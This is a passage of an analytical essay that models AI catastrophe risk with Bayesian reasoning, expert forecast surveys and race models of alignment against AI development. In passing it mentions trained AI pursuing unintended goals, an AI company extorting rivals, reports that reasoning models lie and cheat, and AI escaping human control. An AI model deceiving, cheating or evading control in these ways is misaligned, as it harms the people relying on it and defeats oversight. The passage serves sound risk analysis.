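Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the finished system is trying to achieve. Their main analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for having descendants but produced humans who like sweet things and make sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, training an AI to please its users might produce a system that wants something that only accompanied pleasing users during training. Yudkowsky's earlier *AGI Ruin* lists many such difficulties.

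If they are right, P(H | S) is high, but their argument leaves P(H | not S) more open. Perhaps S is false because human-level AI requires a far deeper understanding of intelligence, which would also help with alignment. Researchers at their institute long regarded such understanding as the most promising route to an aligned AI. Someone who thinks this way will have values like the undecided reader's 0.60 and 0.40. But the replacement for present methods could just as well be another trained network that nobody understands. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning, even if it is not a language model. In that case the argument about growing AI applies to the replacement too, and P(H | not S) is as high as P(H | S).

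Byrnes and Yudkowsky disagree about what imitation does. Yudkowsky often speaks of an actress behind the mask, who can predict a kind character's lines without being kind. Byrnes thinks this image comes from prediction in humans, who expect something and then decide separately what to do about it. A model that has only been pretrained makes no separate decision. If Byrnes is right and there is no actress, a language model's kindness is better evidence about the system that produces it.

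Byrnes and Yudkowsky also read the evolution analogy differently. Evolution shaped people's drives, and those drives then shaped their behaviour, so the result could go wrong at either step. Byrnes expects programmers to write an AI's drives themselves, which removes one of the steps. That makes him somewhat less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about brain-like AI, though he thinks nobody yet knows what to write.

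### Earlier arguments about trained systems

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for focusing on what he called "prosaic" AGI, human-level AI built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the probability of building AGI this way at more than 10%. He expected developers to train such systems by reinforcement learning, and saw no ready way to make them pursue what people want instead of some easily measured score. For instance, an automated company built to maximise profit might outcompete human firms and then influence governments or extort its rivals.

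Christiano worked on this case because researchers could start at once. If human-level AI needs no new ideas, they already know roughly what they will have to align, and having the finished system would speed up the work but not fundamentally change it. They cannot start this way on AI that depends on methods not yet known. Christiano also thought much of the work would carry over even if new ideas turned out to be necessary.

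Researchers disagree about how much alignment work on present methods would carry over to new ones. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), which lays out the field's main disagreements, reports that supporters of safety work on existing methods admit much of it could become irrelevant if the paradigm changes. Christiano wrote in 2023 that more than ten years had passed with essentially no change in the basics that matter for alignment. Byrnes finds this baffling because that period includes both language models and MuZero, a game-playing system that used reinforcement learning, and he considers the two wildly different for alignment.

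Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the optimistic case in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They pointed out that developers choose everything a network learns from and can adjust any of its internal connections, which gives them far more control than parents or governments have over a person. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023). Matthew Barnett, quoted in *Foom & Doom 2*, made a similar argument from GPT-4, which generally does what users mean, not what they literally ask for, and can tell moral from immoral actions fairly reliably. Barnett took this as evidence that getting an AI to identify human values is easier than Yudkowsky's institute had suggested.

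Byrnes grants that the good behaviour of language models is evidence about language models. He mainly objects to extending that evidence to other kinds of AI, which doesn't affect much of the optimists' case for a low P(H | S). But he also thinks their case has weakened since 2023, because developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, and heavy users report that the newer "reasoning" models lie and cheat more than earlier ones.

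### The example with the values exchanged

A second reader agrees with the first about everything except alignment. She gives H a probability of 0.40 if S is true and 0.60 if S is false. The loss data raise her estimates of S and T as much as the first reader's, but her estimate of H falls from 0.50 to 0.45.

The table adds two readers who think S makes no difference to alignment, one because alignment is hard either way and the other because it is easy either way. All four readers use the same probabilities of catastrophe as before for each combination of T and H. Yudkowsky and Soares would use much higher probabilities.

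| Reader's view of alignment | P(H given S) | P(H given not S) | Change in H | C before | C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder with present methods | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.05 | 0.134 | 0.157 |
| Easier with present methods | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.126 | 0.130 |
| Hard either way | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.206 | 0.227 |
| Easy either way | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.060 |

The second reader's estimate of C barely moves because the network has two open paths from the news to C, one through T and one through H, and their effects nearly cancel. If the news had brought AI closer but left alignment as hard as she expects it to be without S, her estimate would have risen by 1.5 percentage points. Easier alignment lowers it by 1.1 points, leaving a net rise of 0.4. Taking alignment first gives a fall of 0.8 and then a rise of 1.2, with the same total.

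The loss data barely changed her overall probability of catastrophe, but it changed which futures she expects. The probability that AI comes early and is not hard to align has gone from 28% to 38%, and the probability that it comes late and is hard to align has gone from 28% to 18%. Early arrivals accounted for 63% of her probability of catastrophe before the news and account for 77% now, so she finds a research programme that needs twenty years to produce results less promising than before.

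Before the loss data, learning only that AI will come early would have raised the first reader's estimate of H but lowered the second reader's from 0.50 to 0.44. To the second reader, an early arrival suggests that present methods succeeded, and she thinks AI built with those methods is easier to align.

The two effects nearly cancel only because of the particular numbers used here. If she lowered P(H | S) to about 0.33, the news would not change C. At 0.20, C would fall by 0.7 points, so faster progress towards human-level AI would be reassuring on balance. The reader who thinks alignment is hard either way learns nothing about H, but her estimate of C still rises by 2.1 points, nearly as much as the first reader's, because AI will probably come sooner.

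### Whether the failure of scaling would be a relief

If S turned out to be false, the second reader's probability of catastrophe would be 11.8%, compared with 13.4% if S were true. Later arrival alone would lower it by 4.7 percentage points, but harder alignment would raise it by 3.1. People who doubt that language models can reach human level often add that there is therefore little to worry about for now. On this reader's estimates, learning that S is false would justify some relief, but only about a third as much as the delay alone suggests.

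Even the delay may be short. Astral Codex Ten estimates it with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In the version the essay uses, if a years have passed since the last breakthrough, the probability of waiting more than t further years for the next one is

a / (a + t)

The transformer, the network design behind language models, appeared nine years before the essay. So there is a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years, and a 25% chance within three. Deep learning was sixteen years old when the essay was written, so there is a 25% chance of an advance that large within about five years. The essay adds that most of the time between the transformer and ChatGPT was spent scaling up, and the data centres for that now exist.

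This method is rough because it relies on a single past interval and ignores what people know about the problem. Neuroscientists have long been looking for the brain's learning method, and an end to progress in language models would not show that they were close to finding it. On the other hand, the essay notes that far more people now work on AI than when the transformer appeared.

Suppose the second reader's date for T is about four years away, and she accepts the 25%. That is only slightly above the 20% chance she already gave to an early arrival without S, and far below the 80% she gave to one with S. Learning that scaling had failed would now lower her risk estimate by 1.1 points instead of 1.6. It would raise her estimate only if she put the chance of an early arrival without S above about 36%. The essay's figures undermine the idea that failure would make the danger remote, but they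 don't show that failure would make no difference.

Byrnes's reason for doubting the relief is stronger. Extra years reduce the danger only if researchers can use them. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* predicts that within several decades researchers would learn to examine an AI system's internals and tell whether it is deceiving them, and gives them about a 50% chance if they have less than ten years. But most of that work would be on existing networks. Byrnes expects the dangerous method to look unimportant until at most two years before superintelligence, which would leave researchers with almost nothing relevant to experiment on until then. He still wants AI to come later, partly because researchers can study the brain in the meantime.

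In the example, this objection applies to the 15% chance of catastrophe when alignment is hard and AI arrives late. That is half the chance for an early arrival, on the assumption that the extra time helps. If a late arrival gave almost no usable warning, the chance might be 25%. The second reader's probability of catastrophe would then be 14.2% if S is true and 16.6% if it is false, so she should hope that scaling works.

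### Evidence about alignment within each branch

The two readers can't settle their disagreement with more loss data, because those data only change how likely they think S is. The readers need evidence about how hard alignment is if S is true, or if it is false.

Byrnes's argument gives a reason to divide S by how present methods succeed. Suppose the second reader gives H a probability of 0.20 if the methods succeed mainly through imitation and 0.60 if they succeed mainly through reinforcement learning. If she thinks the two routes are equally likely, her P(H | S) is still 0.40. Evidence that raised the probability of the reinforcement route to 0.75 would raise P(H | S) to 0.50, but it need not change her estimate of T.

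Outsiders cannot easily tell which route developers are on. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that imitation still dominates, since an hour of computing gives a model far less information in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Byrnes also notes that models still reason in readable language, which he would not expect if reinforcement learning had transformed them.

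One commenter replied that the amount of information is the wrong measure, because a change of goals might take up very little space in a model and matter enormously, while knowing which pastry a Norwegian bakery is famous for takes up space and has nothing to do with alignment. Byrnes answered that goals come partly from pretraining too. A model that continues "I'm cold" with a sentence about putting on a coat already has something like a goal, and once it can use tools it may act on it. He admitted that he could offer no theoretical limit on how fast reinforcement learning could wear away a model's good behaviour. Another commenter doubted the evidence from readable reasoning, because mathematicians also write clear notes about ideas they first had without words. These are good objections, and they leave the readability of a model's reasoning as weak evidence about its goals.

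Observations of behaviour are more direct. Christiano, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, said it would be informative to see whether AI systems become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has described an easy world as one where developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, which quotes him, argues that extinction would be likely even in that world unless governments and developers took the risk more seriously. This position combines a low H with a high C.

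Some observations bear on S and H at once. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* sought Byrnes out after finding that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become surprisingly capable while remaining friendly and open to correction. The capability supports S. If S is true, the friendliness is evidence about H by a bypass path. If the friendliness led the second reader, whose credence in S is now 0.75, to lower P(H | S) from 0.40 to 0.30, her estimate of H would fall by 7.5 percentage points, more than it fell after the loss data. On Byrnes's account, the friendliness leaves P(H | not S) unchanged, because a brain-like AI would not get its motives by imitation.

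There is less evidence about that other branch because the system doesn't exist. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects existing techniques, such as training on human feedback and inspecting a model's internal workings, to transfer to a new kind of AI. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, he also argues that weak versions of any new method will come first, and that developers will combine them with imitation to make them useful sooner. His example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. He estimates that taking such a system from skilled human level to far beyond the best player requires 30 to 300 times as much computing power, enough for the improvement to be visible if other fields are similar.

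Early experiments with new methods could therefore lower P(H | not S) if adding imitation made the resulting AIs behave better, or if familiar safety techniques worked on them. Progress on Byrnes's own research problem, designing a reward function that makes an AI care about people for their own sake, could also lower it. He thinks the human version of that function might be at most a few hundred lines of code.

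## Expert forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress

Experts have estimated the strength of one arrow in the basic network, the one from early human-level AI (T) to catastrophe (C). Their estimates come from the ninth survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and is reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute runs the panel, which includes more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company staff. It also surveys about 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. For many of the harms in this survey, the institute asked how likely or how large each would be under slow AI progress and under rapid progress.

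*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) defines its scenarios by what AI can do by the end of 2030, at roughly human cost and reliability, whether or not anyone adopts it. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that writes literature reviews like a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Under moderate progress, it can do almost any five-day programming job, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere a person could drive. Under rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, or write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and then negotiate the contract. The rapid scenario is therefore close to T with a date of 2030.

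The survey defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The first three rows below cover only catastrophes that AI directly causes.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points | 12.5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 |
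| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 5 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $24 billion | 1.5 |

The institute describes the effect on catastrophe risk as a roughly fivefold increase. That fits 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is 12.5, even though the difference is less than one percentage point. A likely reason is that an AI assistant could hardly kill 10% of humanity by 2030, whereas AI that progresses slowly until 2030 has seventy more years to become more capable by 2100. The 2% in the table therefore includes the risk from AI that advances beyond an assistant after 2030.

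The panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit currently classifies two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert expects the number to stay about the same. If progress is rapid, however, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more. Reaching four would require two of today's eight largest democracies to become authoritarian.

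### One cause with several sensitivities

In these forecasts the speed of AI progress is a common cause, with arrows to catastrophe, cybercrime and democratic decline. The sensitivity formula works as it did for S. Suppose some news shifts 20 points of probability from slow to rapid progress, and bears on the harms only through speed. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 should then rise by

0.20 × (10% − 2%) = 1.6 percentage points

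The same news raises the 2050 figure by 0.8 points and the 2030 figure by 0.18. Expected cybercrime losses in 2031 rise by about $4.8 billion. This estimate is rougher because the formula applies to averages, while the panel's figures are medians, which don't reflect the long upper tail. Under rapid progress, experts see a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more. For democratic decline, the comparison is with an unconditional forecast instead of a slow-progress one, so it can't be used to calculate a sensitivity.

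The risk of catastrophe from causes other than AI seems to depend very little on how fast AI progresses. Under rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, with about 5 percentage points coming from causes other than AI. Under slow progress, experts typically attribute about 30% of the total risk to AI. If AI contributes 2 percentage points, the total is about 6.7%, leaving 4.7% for other causes. Some panel members would dispute this subtraction because they think AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it, so they don't fully separate AI catastrophes from other catastrophes.

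Fast AI progress would increase both cybercrime losses and the risk of catastrophe, so someone who doesn't know how fast AI is advancing should raise her estimate of catastrophe a little when she reads that cybercrime losses have tripled. A researcher who follows AI capabilities closely already knows more about the speed of progress than she could learn from the losses. She might still learn from them that banks and governments defend themselves badly, and that would affect her estimates of other risks however fast AI is advancing.

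AI models asked to make similar forecasts also link faster progress with higher risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. In September, the median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The models also forecast the highest score by any AI on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2027. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. This only weakly confirms the human forecasts, since the models may have learned the link from human writing about AI risk.

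The experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expected it to arrive at different times. If the same is true of catastrophe, people differ mainly in how sensitive their risk estimates are to the speed of AI progress, and much of their disagreement would remain even if they knew that speed.

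### The probability of rapid progress

Combining the conditional forecasts into an overall estimate of risk requires a probability for each scenario. In its first survey, in 2025, LEAP asked experts what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute at first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, which the survey had not asked for.

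The pseudonymous writer titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Two experts should both answer 50% even if they disagree about how likely rapid progress is. One might think it is as likely as not, and expect every panel member to recognise it if it comes. The other might think it very unlikely, but expect half of the members to choose "rapid" whatever happens.

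A forecaster's probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice can differ from her probability that progress will be rapid, so asking only for the first would not be enough. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel would have a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress had been rapid and a 20% chance if it hadn't. Her answer about the panel should be 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%, well above 23%.

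The institute corrected its report. Its researchers defended the question, saying that they can score the answers in 2030, which they could not do with private opinions about what counts as rapid. Asking about the whole panel also limits the influence of a stubborn member who would call any outcome rapid. These are good reasons to include the question, but they don't make the answers probabilities. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, and others probably gave their own credences too, so the 23% mixes answers to different questions in unknown proportions.

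The dispute does not affect the conditional forecasts from 2026, because the experts only had to suppose that a scenario had occurred. There are also better sources for the probability of rapid progress. Karger and colleagues asked for it directly in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of that study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists on average gave 14% to the rapid scenario, 47% to the moderate one and 39% to the slow one. LEAP's eighth survey, covered in the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked less directly. It requested the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AI can outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work. The median expert said 80%, with 2050 as the median year if it happens. This answer is a probability,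 but it still depends partly on how the expert expects the panel to judge.

The economists' 14% may already be out of date. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. In response to METR's findings about Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire human research staff during 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. A reader persuaded by such evidence might well raise the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 34%.

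### What medians leave out

The panel's unconditional medians for an AI catastrophe are 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, each of these would imply a probability of rapid progress. For 2100 it would be

(5 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 38%

The figures for 2030 and 2050 imply 24% and 25%. In all three cases the scenarios describe the state of AI in 2030, so one person's beliefs would have to give the same answer each time.

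The moderate scenario could account for the mismatch. With the economists' probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%, the figures are consistent if the risk under moderate progress is about 6% by 2100, 1.9% by 2050 and 0.27% by 2030. All three lie between the slow and rapid figures, as expected, but they are only illustrative because the economists are a different group from the panel. The update is smaller if the 20 points come from moderate progress instead of slow progress. The risk by 2100 then rises by 0.20 × (10% − 6%), or 0.8 points, half as much as before.

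The other possible explanation is that the medians come from different people. In this invented panel of three, every expert is perfectly consistent:

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Second | 50% | 2% | 4% | 3.0% |
| Third | 90% | 3% | 10% | 9.3% |
| Median | 50% | 2% | 10% | 3.0% |

The first three numbers in the bottom row imply an overall risk of 6%, twice the median, but nobody on this panel holds that set of beliefs. If news led each member to shift 5 points of probability from slow to rapid progress, their risk estimates would rise by 0.95, 0.10 and 0.35 points, while the medians in the bottom row imply a rise of 0.40. The 1.6 points calculated earlier is likewise the update of an imaginary person who holds all of the panel's medians, and real members' updates could be far from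 it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation in the panel's early forecasts. The institute avoided this problem when it estimated AI's share of all catastrophic risk by calculating the share for each respondent before taking the median.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how a survey asks for them. In 2023 the same institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they had to give a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they had to give odds and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. The 0.08% estimate for 2030 and the ratio of 12.5 based on it are therefore less reliable than the larger figures.

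The survey had no question about how hard alignment is, so each conditional forecast is an average over H. One expert might think that, if progress is rapid, alignment has a 60% chance of being hard, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% if it is hard and 2.5% if it isn't. Another might put those figures at 40%, 22% and 2%. Both would report a 10% risk under rapid progress, but learning that alignment is hard would raise the first expert's estimate by 5 percentage points and the second's by 12. The panel's answers also don't show whether its members see rapid progress as good or bad news about H, the question that divided the two readers of the loss data.

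### Seeing and doing

The median expert forecast cybercrime losses of $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. AI capabilities in 2030 cannot cause fraud in 2026, so the experts must have reasoned that if progress is rapid by 2030, it was probably already fast in 2026. Their answers show what they would infer from seeing rapid progress, which may differ from what would happen if someone caused it.

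The same applies to catastrophe. Weak regulation, for example, could make rapid progress more likely and also make AI more dangerous at any speed. Suppose an expert thinks regulation is as likely to be weak as strong, and for simplicity ignores the moderate scenario. She gives rapid progress a probability of 60% under weak regulation and 20% under strong regulation. Her estimates of the risk by 2100 are:

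| | Weak regulation | Strong regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | 12% | 4% |
| Slow progress | 4% | 1% |

If she learns that progress was rapid, the probability of weak regulation rises to 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%, and the risk is 0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 4% = 10%. If she learns that progress was slow, the probability of weak regulation falls to one third and the risk is 2%. These two risks are the panel's medians for 2100.

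Now suppose she could set the speed herself and leave regulation alone. Weak regulation would keep its probability of 50%, because her own choice of speed is no evidence about it. The risk would be 8% if she chose rapid progress and 2.5% if she chose slow. Rapid progress therefore adds 5.5 points of risk. The other 2.5 points of the 8-point gap come from what the speed reveals about regulation. In the notation that Pearl introduced for this distinction, the first calculation gives P(C | rapid) and the second gives P(C | do(rapid)):

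P(C | do(rapid)) = P(C | rapid, weak) P(weak) + P(C | rapid, strong) P(strong)

The second formula is correct only if speed and catastrophe have no common cause besides regulation. There may be others, and some could work in the opposite direction. For example, easy alignment might let companies build on their own systems faster. Rapid progress would then be partly a sign that alignment is easy, and the speed itself would add more danger than the gap suggests.

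Regulation may also respond to progress. The median expert on the panel gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, has a 62% chance by 2050, and some panel members expected such events to lead to protective rules before anything worse happened. If governments adopt rules because AI is advancing quickly, those rules are an effect of speed, and holding them fixed would hide part of that effect. The calculation above should therefore include only regulation that was already settled.

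An official deciding whether to slow AI down needs the 5.5-point difference. A forecaster reading the news usually needs the 8-point difference, but this depends on the news. Suppose a test result shows that AI is advancing quickly, without showing why. If it raises the expert's probability of rapid progress by 20 points, her risk estimate rises by 0.20 × 8 = 1.6 points. Suppose instead that someone has found a better way to train AI, which has no bearing on regulation. If this news raises her probability of rapid progress by the same 20 points whether regulation is weak or strong, her risk estimate rises by only 0.20 × 5.5 = 1.1 points.

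In the second case, speed is a collider because the new method and regulation both affect it. Even if she already knew that progress was rapid, learning about the method would lower her estimate of the risk of catastrophe, because the method explains the speed and so makes weak regulation less likely. Speed screens off the test result from catastrophe, but not the discovery of the method.

Surveys can ask forecasters what effect an intervention would have, as well as what they would expect after observing something. Economists in the study by Karger and colleagues expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050 under rapid progress, but attributed only about half of the fall to AI. They also estimated the effects of six policies. For example, they expected job retraining to raise the share by one percentage point in 2030 under rapid progress,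 but saw only a 10% chance that the government would adopt it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change the risk of a large human-caused epidemic. LEAP could similarly ask how much the risk of catastrophe would fall if governments slowed AI progress and changed nothing else.

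## Models of a race between alignment and AI development: the link that remains

Someone who is certain that deep learning leads to human-level AI may still not know when it will get there. Governments might slow the work down, a war might cut off the chip supply, or companies might press ahead at full speed. Even though S is settled, the date still affects her estimate of C through the direct arrow from T to C, because an early arrival leaves less time to solve alignment and prepare institutions.

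In the running example, the neighbour who is sure of S can calculate the size of this effect. If he learns that AI will come early, his probability of catastrophe is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20. If he learns that it will come late, his probability is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.098. His estimate of H is 0.60 either way, so the whole 10.2-percentage-point difference comes from the direct link.

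Most of that difference comes from an invented assumption that extra time halves the danger when alignment is hard. Two models can be used to estimate how much extra time reduces the danger.

### Letting alignment come first

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of AI risk multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps that must all go badly. The product contains no dates, so it can't show whether researchers would have solved alignment before the last step.

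An entry in a 2023 essay contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy added the dates by modeling the future as a race between three outcomes. The first is AI escaping human control, which requires getting through Carlsmith's steps. The second is an alignment solution so complete that this danger disappears. The third is any other disaster that would end the race first, such as an asteroid impact or a permanent totalitarian government. The author had surveyed the AI risk community in 2022 and set the probability of each step to the average answer. A computer then simulated the race thousands of times, drawing the length of each stage at random from the survey, and recorded which outcome came first.

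If the outcomes of the steps are independent of the dates, the calculation amounts to

P(AI catastrophe) = P(every step goes badly) × P(the catastrophe comes before alignment and before any other disaster)

The older kind of estimate, which uses only the first factor, gave a 9.8% risk from out-of-control AI. The race model gave 6.7%, about a third less, so the second factor must be about 0.68.

The survey's median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060. If both happened on their median dates, alignment would come just too late. But suppose the catastrophe is equally likely to be due in 2040 or 2070, and alignment in 2045 or 2075, with all four combinations equally likely. Alignment is still five years late on average, but it arrives in time in one combination (alignment in 2045, catastrophe due in 2070), so the risk falls from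 100% to 75%.

The author also moved the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 and kept the other inputs the same, which isolates the direct link. The later date roughly halved the risk. Each year of delay added about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good future with AI, though the author doubted that the model was good enough for such a fine judgement.

Some of the reduction in the probability of AI catastrophe was offset by higher probabilities of nuclear war and totalitarian rule, so humanity's total risk fell by less than a third. Treating alignment as a single event is also crude. The risk fell further in an exploratory version where humanity could also win the race by developing a test that shows whether an AI is safe before anyone gives it dangerous work.

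Whether the dates for alignment and AI development are correlated matters as much as their averages. If AI tools speed up both kinds of work, the two dates may tend to be early together or late together. If they always did in the four-date example, 2040 would be paired with 2045, and 2070 with 2075. Alignment would be the later of the two in both pairs, so allowing for uncertain dates would not lower the risk.

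### What waiting costs

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, weighs the benefit of more alignment research against the other dangers that continue while the world waits for AI. The paper uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. A step risk comes all at once with a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. Delay gives researchers time to make that step safer, but state risks build up meanwhile.

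The comparison uses these inputs, where an existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects:

- Superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Each year of alignment research lowers that by 1 percentage point, so the risk after t years is 50 − t percent.
- Natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage together add about 0.003 points a year, according to estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord.
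- Other new technologies are step risks too. Ord gives 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics this century, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers and 1 in 50 for a remaining group. If they are independent, the total is 1 − (29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50), or about 8%.

If state risks are the only danger of waiting, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. McAleese is less sure that delay is worthwhile when the other technologies are included, because their 8% risk is close to the 10% that Ord gives for AI this century, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent those disasters if it came first. But whether to wait one more year depends on yearly rates. Spread evenly over the century, the 8% comes to about 0.08 points a year, a twelfth of the risk that a year of alignment research is assumed to remove. On these figures, hurrying would make sense only if the other dangers were concentrated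 in the next few years.

The figure of 1 percentage point a year is a guess. McAleese expected the easiest discoveries to run out, but thought that more researchers and more relevant experiments would make up for it. One reader objected that going from 2% to 1% should take much longer than going from 50% to 49%. If research instead removed 2% of the remaining risk each year, the first year's gain would be the same, but after fifty years the risk would be 18% instead of zero. The case for waiting would still hold, because each year of waiting would do more good than harm for more than a century.

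McAleese's inputs imply that each year of delay reduces risk by about 0.9 percentage points after subtracting the other dangers, nine times the figure from the race model. Most of the gap comes from the initial risk, which is 50% in McAleese's model and about 10% in the race model. The proportional effect of delay differs much less, with each year removing 2% of the initial risk in McAleese's model and about 1% in the race model.

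### Forecasts by arrival date

Earlier surveys asked when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, but not how the danger depends on when AI arrives. Eli Lifland, posting as elifland (2022), asked readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum about this in *Forecasting thread*. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe if AGI, roughly human-level AI, arrived in each of several periods.

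Lifland's own overall figure was about 50%. The other half consisted of three kinds of success:

- Alignment turns out to be fairly easy (10%). Timing probably matters little here.
- Researchers solve a hard problem without much help from governments, probably using weaker AIs to align stronger ones (20%). Lifland guessed that extra time matters most in this case.
- Researchers solve it with governments or companies slowing development down (20%). More time might bring more warning signs, but it might also put less cautious developers in the lead, so Lifland expected only a slight benefit.

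The table gives some of the answers, along with figures from *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022), a question that grew out of the thread and was posted on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Daniel Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Katja Grace is known for surveys of AI researchers. The last column applies the sensitivity formula to news that moves 20 percentage points of probability from the latest period to the earliest.

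| Forecaster | 2025–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 | Rise in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 8.0 |
| Lifland | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 3.0 |
| Greenblatt | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% | 5.0 |
| Grace | 12% | 11% | 8% | 4% | 1.6 |
| Pope | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% | 0.4 |
| Metaculus | 50% | 28% | 16% | 15% | 7.0 |

Almost everyone gave a lower risk for later dates, although one participant's figure rose from 36% for the late 2020s to 63% after 2060. The participants chose to take part, and one asked which definition of AGI to use but got no reply in the thread, so the answers are better evidence of how much people differ than of the true size of the effect.

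Like the expert panel's forecasts, they mix the direct effect of a date with what the date indicates about other things. Before seeing the loss data, the undecided reader in the running example would have put the probability of catastrophe at 19.0% on learning that AI will come early and 7.7% on learning that it will come late. If she could set the date herself without learning anything about S, the probabilities would be 17.5% and 8.5%. The direct effect therefore accounts for 9.0 points of the 11.3-point gap. The other 2.3 points come from what the date indicates about S, and through S about alignment.

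Lifland's remark about easy alignment fits the running example, in which an early arrival adds 15 points of risk if alignment is hard but only 3 if it isn't. An early arrival therefore adds 13.8 points for someone who gives H a probability of 0.90 whatever happens to S, and 4.2 points for someone who gives H a probability of 0.10. Similarly, it should add more to Kokotajlo's risk estimate than to that of Pope, who thinks AI is easy to control and is far less worried.

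But great pessimism can also make the arrival date unimportant. Habryka, another participant, gave a 92% chance of a bad outcome if advanced AI arrives in the late 2020s and 87% if it arrives between 2040 and 2060. Extra time matters most to people who think alignment is hard but could be solved with a few more decades of work.

### The reason for a delay

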